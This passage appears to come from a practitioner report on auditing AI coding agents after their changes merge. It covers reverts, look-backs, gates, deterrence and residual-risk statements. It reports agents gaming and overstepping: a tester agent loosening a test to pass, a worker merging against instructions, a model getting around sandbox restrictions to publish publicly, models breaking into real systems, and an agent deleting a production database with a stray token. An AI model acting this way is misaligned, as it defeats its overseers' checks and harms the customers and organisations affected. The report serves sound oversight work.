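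The team should contain the problem before investigating the cause. The tester merges about four changes a day, so a week's investigation could add 28 more changes with the same fault. The team can require a person's approval for every change to an existing test, or pause the tester. It should also hold any release that includes the pull request, and copy the session log before the agent product deletes it.

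Next, the team decides whether to revert the change or repair it. Reverting the whole pull request would restore the strict discount test but also bring back the rounding error that the agent correctly fixed. Restoring only the discount test would make it fail, because the agent widened the test to get around a failure. It is probably better to have the billing team check the rounding fix, restore the one-cent limit, and fix the discount calculation so that the test passes.

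#### Why old changes are harder to revert

A revert is a new change that undoes an old one by removing the lines it added and restoring the lines it deleted. This is easy right after the merge, but if someone has since edited the same lines, a person has to decide which edits to keep. A revert without such a conflict can still break the software, for example when newer code in another file calls a function that the revert removes. Tests catch some of these failures, but not where the violation weakened the tests.

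Suppose agents merge 40 changes a day, and each merge after a violation has a 1% chance of building on the code the violation changed. The chance that nothing has built on that code is 67% after one day and 6% after a week. By the time a monthly audit finds the violation, the team will usually have to repair it by hand.

#### Finding the cause and looking back

The cause of a violation might be an ambiguous brief, an overly broad permission, a faulty script, or a tendency of the model. The session log shows what the agent did but not always why. To investigate, a team can give the same agent the same brief 20 times in a copy of the repository. If the agent loosens the discount test in most of these runs, the team can change the brief alone, and then the permissions alone, to see which change stops it. If the agent never loosens the test in 20 runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is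 still 14%, so the original violation wasn't necessarily a rare event.

Once the team knows the cause, it does a look-back, re-examining all earlier changes that may share that cause. If the fault is a sentence in the tester's brief, the team re-examines everything the tester has merged since that sentence was added. If the fault is the model, the team also re-examines changes by other agents that use it.

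A look-back can cost far more than the audit that led to it. Examining all 720 changes from six months of the tester's work, at the illustrative $50 each, would cost $36,000. Here a program can first pick out the changes that edited existing tests. If there were 150 of these, examining only those would cost $7,500.

### The Linux kernel's look-back of 2021

The developers of the Linux kernel, the open-source core of many operating systems, carried out a large retrospective review in April and May 2021. People rather than AI agents had written the code, but the review followed the same steps.

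In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches (proposed changes) under false names to see whether the kernel's reviewers would notice. On 6 April 2021, the university sent a different patch, which two developers objected to. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, took it as a continuation of the experiment. According to *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021), he prepared reverts of 190 earlier commits from the university's email addresses and set aside 68 more that needed individual attention. He could not revert some of the 68 because developers had already reverted or repaired them. Some of the suspect commits had also reached the stable versions, so developers had to correct those too.

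Kroah-Hartman told maintainers to reject new patches from the university by default, and explained the mass revert by writing, "For now, it's better to be safe." The kernel developer Roeck (2021), who quotes this announcement in a reply on the project's mailing list, agreed and pointed to one earlier commit that had failed to release a lock, a bug that somebody later fixed.

The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, then organised a re-review of 435 commits associated with the university. It published its report on 5 May, two weeks after the announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the counts:

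| Finding | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 349 | 80.2% |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 | 9.0% |
| Faulty, but fixed by a later commit | 25 | 5.7% |
| No longer relevant | 12 | 2.8% |
| Older than the research group | 9 | 2.1% |
| Withdrawn at the author's request | 1 | 0.2% |

The re-review took many people. A reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) says the report thanks 85 developers for it, which is about five commits each on average. The plan was to revert and replace the 39 faulty commits before kernel version 5.13, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. Kroah-Hartman's final set of fixes reverted 37 patches, as Sharma reports in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. It paired the reverts with corrected changes so that the kernel would not lose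 any real fixes.

A mass revert is a poor final repair, even if it is a defensible way to contain a problem. Four in five of the commits were correct, and many had fixed bugs that a mass revert would have brought back. According to another comment on the LWN page, the developers dropped a proposed revert whenever reviewers found the original commit valid.

The suspected cause, sabotage, also turned out to be largely wrong. Kees Cook, a member of the board, wrote to the mailing list on 22 April that the vast majority of the patches seemed to be in good faith (Cook, 2021, in a reply to the revert announcement). On 6 May, Cook added that the review had found some unintentional flaws. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says that the deliberate test consisted of four patches, one of them valid,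 and that none got past review. If so, sabotage explains none of the 64 commits that were faulty when they entered the kernel. The look-back was still useful, because it found 39 faults that nobody had repaired. But the published counts cover only the university's commits, so they can't show whether its error rate was unusual.

The board's list of senders was also incomplete. The university disclosed that a visiting student had sent four patches from a private Gmail address that wasn't on the list. This omission did no harm because nobody had merged those patches. But a company that searches for an agent's earlier work by account name could easily miss merged changes if the agent had sometimes used a developer's account.

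### Correcting the cause and verifying the correction

After the look-back, the team has to stop the violation from recurring. The quickest correction is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. Manji counted 45 such standing corrections at Bashi AI, written between 21 September and 8 October 2026 and stored in files for later agent sessions to read. Of these, 3 were backed by a mechanism such as a script or a platform setting, 7 were partially backed, and 35 existed only as text. The exact split is uncertain because an AI model helped with the classification and no second person checked it.

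A text-only correction works only if a later session receives the file and follows it. The Bashi AI worker that merged two pull requests had been explicitly told to take no action, so there is little reason to expect a second instruction to be more reliable. In the CODE-KIT experiments described earlier, written permission rules alone also hardly changed the average rate of misbehaviour.

Bashi AI's response to its faulty merge script was a stronger correction. The team changed the script to read the required test's own result on the last commit instead of a summary status, wrote a rule against recording a merge as passing without that result, and switched GitHub's branch protection back on. The script and the branch protection can still block a change that fails the test, even if an agent never reads the rule.

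The equivalent for the tester would be a gate that holds any change to an existing test until someone from the team that owns the code approves it. The team should also reword the brief to make the agent's limits clearer, so that it wastes less time on changes the gate would reject.

How the team verifies a correction depends on its kind. If the correction is a mechanism, such as a gate, the team can test it in an afternoon by trying to get past it. Someone uses the tester's account in a copy of the repository to try deleting a test, skipping one, widening an accepted range and altering the test command. If the gate lets any of these changes through, the correction has failed.

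Checking whether a reworded brief works requires a sample of the agent's later work, which takes much longer. Suppose the tester edits existing tests in about 20 changes a month. To show that it now loosens tests in fewer than 5% of those changes, examiners with a sensitivity of 0.6 would need 99 audits without a finding, or about five months of the tester's work. The team can shorten the wait by running the new brief on test tasks in a copy of the repository, although agents may behave differently there.

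A clean audit the following month is weak evidence that a correction worked. If 1% of changes had contained violations and the correction had no effect, the next audit would still find no violations 70% of the time.

### Rules for moving a class between audit and gate

Before seeing any audit results, a team should set rules for when to add a gate. A team that decides after each finding tends to overreact to embarrassing violations and explain away less noticeable ones.

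Factories have long adjusted inspection to a supplier's record using ISO 2859-1, an international standard for accepting or rejecting batches of goods by sampling. Its 1999 edition provides for normal, tightened and reduced inspection. A supplier starts on normal inspection. If the inspector rejects two out of five or fewer consecutive batches, tightened inspection begins, with stricter criteria for accepting a batch. The supplier returns to normal inspection after five accepted batches in a row. If rejections under tightened inspection reach five, the inspector stops accepting goods until the supplier has improved its process. Reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples, requires a long run of good batches, steady production and the consent of the authority in charge, and it ends if a single batch is rejected.

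These rules suit agents because they make trust easier to lose than to regain and include a point at which sampling stops. But like Dodge's plan, they apply to inspection before delivery. When changes have already been merged, one serious violation may be enough to justify a gate.

The invented organisation might adopt these rules:

| Severity | Example | Audit to gate | Gate to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
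| Severe | Changed build permission | One confirmed violation | Only after a redesign that makes the harm reversible |
| Moderate | Loosened test outside payments and logins | Two confirmed violations in any three monthly audits | A mechanism addresses the cause, and 427 changes in a row reach the gate without a detected violation |
| Minor | Stray edit to internal documentation | No gate; three in one month double the next sample | Not applicable; two clean months restore the usual sample |

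A gate should normally already cover a severe class of violation. The first row applies when the gate had a gap or the team had misjudged the class.

Before adopting a rule, the team should calculate how often it would trigger. The rule for moderate violations covers 180 audits. With *s* = 0.6, it would send a class to the gate in about 2% of three-month periods if the violation rate were 0.2%, 29% if it were 1%, and 97% if it were 5%. If the team considers a rate of 1% intolerable, this rule is too slow and the team needs more audits. If 1% is acceptable, the rule will sometimes impose a gate unnecessarily.

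The figure of 427 comes from the gate's records. If a share *p* of changes contain violations, a gate that catches 70% of violations detects one in 0.7*p* of the changes it checks. If *p* were 1%, the gate would have a 5% chance of checking 427 changes without detecting a violation. The organisation merges 40 changes a day, so a gate on all of them would collect this evidence in about eleven days, while the monthly audit would need more than eight months. The gate has to log both the violations it blocks and the changes it passes so that they can be counted.

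The written rules should also define how to count several violations from one session. Counting them as one event makes sense for the switching rule, because they may come from a single bad decision, but the look-back should cover each violation. The rules should also require the team to restart the count whenever it changes the agents' model or standing prompt.

The Linux developers had to settle such terms during the dispute. They began rejecting the university's patches by default on 21 April, and the board issued its recommendations for restoring trust two weeks later. According to Tom's Hardware, one recommendation was to have an experienced developer help the university improve its patches before it sent them.

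### Whether audits deter violations

An audit that catches 3% of violations would be more valuable if it also discouraged the other 97%. Audits can do this to people, because people expect consequences. In the simplest version, someone who breaks a rule gains *G*, faces a probability *d* of detection, and loses *L* if caught. Breaking the rule doesn't pay when

d × L > G

With *d* = 0.03, the penalty has to be more than 33 times the gain. Suppose a developer saves half an hour by letting an agent approve a change that the developer should have read. The expected penalty outweighs that gain only if being caught means more than about 17 hours of lost work for the developer, or something equally unwelcome. A look-back helps because one finding can lead auditors to the developer's earlier violations.

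Game theorists call this an inspection game when the inspector also chooses how much to inspect. If nobody breaks the rules, inspection wastes money and the inspector is tempted to stop. If the inspector stops, breaking the rules becomes worthwhile again. A team that cuts its audit after a year of clean results may therefore remove the deterrent that produced those results, at least for its human developers.

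The condition assumes someone who knows the detection probability, cares about the penalty and remembers both when deciding what to do. An agent that starts from a fresh brief may know nothing of past audits. Withdrawing its permission to merge prevents further merges, but there is no reason to assume that the agent would have acted to avoid losing that permission. Its behaviour will change only if someone changes its instructions, permissions or training.

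Training a model on audit findings would penalise only the violations that examiners noticed, so it could reinforce the kinds they tend to overlook. The team would then see fewer findings while the violation rate stayed the same or rose.

A team could also announce the audit in the agent's brief, for example "Auditors examine 5% of merged changes for role violations." It should test whether this works before relying on it. It could run the same tasks in a copy of the repository under three otherwise identical briefs: one without the sentence, one that gives 5%, and one that gives 100%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 10% to 5%, it would need about 435 runs under each brief. Examiners should check the session logs as well as the diffs, because an agent that knows about the audit might commit its violations where auditors don't look. If the rate fell only under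 the 100% brief, announcing a 5% audit would not deter that agent.

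## Estimating the risk that remains after merge

An organisation that can't count on its audit to deter agents has to expect further violations and estimate the harm they will do. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains when every control works as designed. The invented organisation's examiners read only one change in twenty, so they could do everything the team asked and still leave most violations in the code. A manager who leaves a class of violation to the audit accepts that harm, and first needs a rough idea of its size.

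### Where the remaining harm comes from

Suppose again that 1% of merged changes contain a violation, or 144 a year, and that all of these are stray edits to internal documentation. As in the earlier cost comparison, each does $50 of harm if the audit finds it and $200 if it doesn't.

| Part of the residual risk | Violations a year | Harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Violations outside the sample | 136.8 | $27,360 |
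| Violations in the sample that examiners miss | 2.9 | $576 |
| Harm before discovery, from violations that examiners find | 4.3 | $216 |
| Acts that leave no trace in a pull request | Unknown | Unknown |

Nearly all of the known harm comes from changes that nobody audited. If examiners noticed every violation in the changes they audited, they would find 7.2 a year instead of 4.3, and the company would save only $432. Better examiners mainly improve the estimate of the violation rate. To reduce the harm, the team has to audit more changes or use each finding to prevent later violations.

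The last row has no figures because such acts appear only in session logs, if anywhere, so clean audits of pull requests cannot set an upper limit on how often they occur.

Some harm also remains after a revert, and it can arise in any row of the table. ASD (2026), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, gives a small example from a news report, in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. Correcting the assistant's instructions afterwards would not by itself have restored the other customer's place.

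For each class of violation, the team can split its harm estimate into harm that a revert would end and harm that would remain. A loosened test stops doing harm once the team restores it, but a fault that reached customers in the meantime has already harmed them. Earlier discovery helps only with harm that builds up over time.

### How many violations occur before the audit finds one

The table above treats each violation separately, but many violations share a cause, such as a badly worded brief. Once the audit finds one of these violations, the team can correct the cause and stop the rest. The remaining risk then depends on how many violations that cause produces before the audit first finds one.

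The audit has a probability of *f* × *s*, or 3%, of finding a given violation. On average, the first one it finds is therefore about the 33rd (1 / 0.03). If the fault produces 12 violations a month, it takes nearly three months to produce that many.

In practice the fault lasts somewhat longer, because auditors draw the sample at the end of the month and more violations merge before then. The chance that one monthly audit finds at least one of 12 violations is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. The first finding therefore takes 3.3 audits on average (1 / 0.31), by which time 39 violations have merged.

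| Violations from one fault | Chance of a finding within a month | Chance of a finding within a year | Average time to the first finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 a month | 84% | Nearly 100% | 1.2 months |
| 12 a month | 31% | 99% | 3.3 months |
| 1 a month | 3% | 31% | 2.8 years |
| 1 a year | 0.25% | 3% | 33 years |

Some faults would go undetected for much longer than average. At 12 violations a month, one fault in three would get through three monthly audits without a finding, and one in nine would get through six.

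The figure of 33 violations before the first finding doesn't depend on how quickly they occur, so the harm done by then depends mostly on how bad each violation is. Thirty-three stray documentation edits would cost about $6,700, while 33 changes to build permissions, at the illustrative $50,000 each, would cost about $1.7 million.

Sampling therefore suits violations that are frequent, mild and persistent. If they are frequent, the audit soon finds one, and if they are mild, the company can tolerate the ones that came before it. Persistence matters because a finding is most useful when it prevents later violations. If a faulty prompt was in use for only a week and caused three violations, the audit has a 9% chance of finding any of them, and by then there is no faulty prompt left to correct. Sampling works worst for a rare, severe violation, because the audit will probably miss it and can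 find it only after the damage is done.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows how rare the severe cases can be. In July 2026 the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. The models were asked to break into simulated systems and told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some test machines connected. In six of the runs, across three incidents, a model broke into a real organisation's systems.

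Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random 5% sample, or about 7,050 runs, would have had a 26% chance of including any of the six. A random sample of 60 runs would have had about a 1 in 390 chance. Anthropic reviewed all the runs and identified the three incidents by the day after the review started.

The earliest incidents dated from April, so they went undiscovered for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic had begun the review only because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar problem. The rate doesn't carry over to ordinary coding work, because these models were doing tasks that called for an attack and were running without some of the usual safeguards.

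### What a larger sample or a full check would change

The invented organisation could spend more on its audit, spread the same effort differently, or add a program that checks every merged change. The next table compares these options for a fault that causes 12 violations a month. The full check runs every night, and its cost depends on the program.

| Arrangement | Monthly cost of audits | Chance of finding a given violation | Chance of a finding in the first month | Average number of violations merged before discovery |
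|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 audits once a month | $3,000 | 3% | 31% | 39 |
| 120 audits once a month | $6,000 | 6% | 52% | 23 |
| 30 audits twice a month | $3,000 | 3% | 31% | 36 |
| 60 audits once a month, and a full check that recognises one violation in ten | $3,000 | 13% | 80% | 9 |
| 60 audits once a month, and a full check that recognises half | $3,000 | 52% | Over 99% | 2 |

Doubling the sample nearly halves the number of violations before discovery, but also doubles the auditing work. It helps much less with a single severe act, which would still have a 94% chance of going undetected.

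Auditing twice as often with the same yearly effort brings the first finding of the fault forward by only about eight days on average. It also halves the average wait before auditors can select a given violation.

The full check helps most, even if it recognises only a small share of violations. A program might miss most loosened tests but recognise every deleted one. If a faulty brief leads the tester to loosen nine tests for every one it deletes, the program will usually find a deletion within the first month, and a look-back can then find the loosened tests.

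This works only if the fault produces some violations that the program can recognise. If the tester only widens accepted ranges and the program looks only for deletions, the check adds nothing and the figures in the first row apply.

### What happens to agents' code after it merges

An organisation might hope to replace the invented 1% with field data. Three studies have tracked agents' code after the merge, and their results at first seem to conflict.

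*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line, it recorded whether a later commit changed or removed it, and what that commit was for. Overall, the estimated rate of change or removal was 11% higher for agents' lines than for people's, but the difference was not significant, with a 95% interval from 15% lower to 45% higher.

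The reasons for the later changes did differ. Agents' lines had a 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance, which includes bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, though the interval is wide, from 2% to 108%. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. A security scanner reported 1.51 times as many serious weaknesses per line in agents' code as in people's. Such a scanner can run as a full check.

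The study also compared projects by the share of pull requests they merged without review. For each additional 10 percentage points in that share, the maintenance burden of agents' code relative to people's was about 6% higher, though the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to about 12%. This burden includes every later change to a line, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean more repairs. Unreviewed merging and the five other project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation among 177 projects.

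*Who Finishes the Job?*, the source of the 4.5% figure for verified follow-up fixes within 30 days, counted pull requests instead of lines. For each of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, it looked for a later fix that edited at least one of the same files. It found candidates for 22.9% of the merges. People labelled a small sample of these candidates, and an AI model then judged whether each of the others repaired the specific change that had been merged. A person rechecked some of the model's verdicts, and 90% of the confirmed fixes in that recheck were real.

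Over a shorter period that covered both groups, 3.68% of agents' merges and 2.34% of people's needed a verified fix. The earlier figure of 1.62 is an odds ratio within the same repositories, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.39. The percentages are minimums, because the method misses fixes made in other files or after 30 days.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, checked 26,283 merged pull requests for reverts within 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5% for people's changes, clearly lower for Codex's and higher for Devin's. The other three agents' rates did not differ significantly from people's.

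| Agent | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% (2 of 63) | 10.5% |

Codex has the highest rate of follow-up fixes and the lowest rate of reverts. This could happen if its work is useful but slightly faulty, because teams tend to fix changes they want to keep and revert those they don't.

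Kraishan counted a revert when a later commit touched the pull request's most-changed file and had a message that looked like a revert message. As Kraishan notes, this misses cases where developers quietly rewrite a change. It presumably also counts reverts of other people's changes to the same file, which could raise the rates for busy files.

The comparison groups differ too. *Who Finishes the Job?* compared agents with people inside the same repositories. Kraishan's data on people's changes come from 810 repositories, but the revert figures for agents cover many others. Codex alone accounts for 17,756 merges in the agent figures, while all five agents together opened only 9,750 pull requests in the 810 repositories. Part of Codex's low revert rate may therefore reflect the projects that use it. Both studies use pull requests from July 2025 or earlier, whereas Xia and Miller include work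 by agents up to May 2026.

All three studies are observational, so nobody assigned tasks to agents and people at random. Teams may give agents easier work, or work that nobody else wants. Projects that skip review may also have weaker tests or less experienced maintainers, so a team that started reviewing every change could not count on a 6% fall in maintenance for each 10 points.

The studies measured defects and later edits, not role violations, so using 4.5% as the violation rate *p* would be a guess.

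The studies are more useful for planning the examination. Half of the follow-up fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, and the agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of them. By the time of a monthly audit, an agent may have rewritten the lines that contained a violation. Examiners should therefore read each change as it was when it was merged, even if the current code looks fine.

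The burden may also grow as agents write more of a codebase. Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, commits in the following month had about 8% higher odds of being corrective. An estimate of residual risk based on a team's first months with agents could therefore soon be too low.

### When discovery comes too late

Public incidents can't show how often severe violations happen, because companies and journalists mostly report the striking ones. But these incidents are useful for checking whether an after-merge audit could have helped at all.

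#### A result that became public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to submit them as a pull request on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its sandbox, the isolated environment where it ran, and then opened a pull request in the benchmark's public repository.

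OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it and used the model's method in their own submissions, several of which set new records. The harm was probably slight, since what became public without permission was a useful research result. Closing the pull request would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a customer's data.

An audit of changes merged into the company's own repositories would have missed this pull request, which was in someone else's repository. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model, then added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions in a session and can pause the work. In a small set of replayed cases, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, although OpenAI gives no figures. Unlike an audit of merged changes, such a monitor can act before the harm is complete.

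When an agent publishes something harmful, removing it an hour later can be too late. In one of the three incidents Anthropic found, a model uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry. The registry's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

#### A deleted production database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental companies to manage bookings and payments. The startup's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and did so using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held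 the live data and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane alerted the hosting company, Railway, within ten minutes. Even with such fast discovery, rental companies had customers arriving for cars the next morning and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the companies reconstruct recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

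Crane wrote this account before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data. Railway later did, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of the incident. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane confirmed the recovery, and puts the disruption at 30 hours. Recovering the data could not undo the disruption to the rental companies.

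The agent sent the deletion command directly to Railway, so it would not have appeared in any pull request, and even an audit of every merged change would have missed it. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, but the two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have had one. Crane writes that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but Railway's process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

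Railway has since given customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion, even if a program sent the command directly (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Customers could already undo deletions made through the company's website this way. With that window, PocketOS could have restored its database minutes after the deletion.

An undo window reduces residual risk only if someone discovers the violation before the window closes. If the invented organisation draws its sample at the end of a 30-day month, the 48-hour window will already have closed for violations from the first 28 days. For each class of violation, the team should treat the harm as permanent if discovery takes longer than the undo window. An alert for every deletion would suit a 48-hour window much better than a monthly audit.

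### A residual-risk statement

After each audit, someone with authority over the agents should accept the remaining risk in writing. Otherwise, the examiners may believe they have reported the audit's limits while managers believe the audit has dealt with the problem. This person should be responsible for the systems or customers at risk. The audit team's leader is a poor choice because they have a reason to present the audit as sufficient.

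The statement should cover only the classes of violation that the team has decided to leave to the audit. It should give the upper bound even when examiners found nothing. The invented organisation's manager could sign this one after a clean month:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Classes covered | We rely on the after-merge audit to detect unrequested edits to internal documentation, unrequested tidying of code in an agent's own folder, missing disclosures, and loosened tests outside payments and logins. |
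| Result and bound | Examiners audited 60 of last month's 1,200 merged changes, chosen at random, and confirmed no violations. If examiners notice 60% of violations, fewer than 8.1% of the changes (97) contained one, at 95% confidence. The bound for any single class is weaker. |
| Exposure time | A violation that the audit finds may have been in the code for up to six weeks, including two weeks of examination. The audit will miss 97 of every 100 individual violations. A fault that causes 12 violations a month will continue for nearly four months on average before we find it. |
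| Harm accepted | If all 97 violations were documentation edits, they would cost up to $19,400 for the month, at $200 each. We have no reliable estimate for loosened tests. |
| Not covered | The audit does not cover actions on live systems or other organisations' websites, or file reads and commands in sessions without a log. It cannot undo harm that remains after a revert. Gates and account permissions, which we test separately, control secrets, releases, build settings and access rights. |
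| Owner | The head of engineering accepts this risk and has the authority to revert changes, suspend agents and order a look-back. |
| Valid until | This statement expires at the next monthly audit, or earlier if we change the agents' model, standing prompt or permissions. |
| Signature | Name and date |

If the owner won't accept one of these items, the team can change the control behind it. More audits or better examiners would lower the bound, and a full check would shorten the exposure time for violations that a program can recognise. For actions on live systems, the agents need narrower permissions. To produce the missing estimate for loosened tests, the team could take a few of those tests, list the faults each one used to catch, and ask what those faults would cost if they reached customers.
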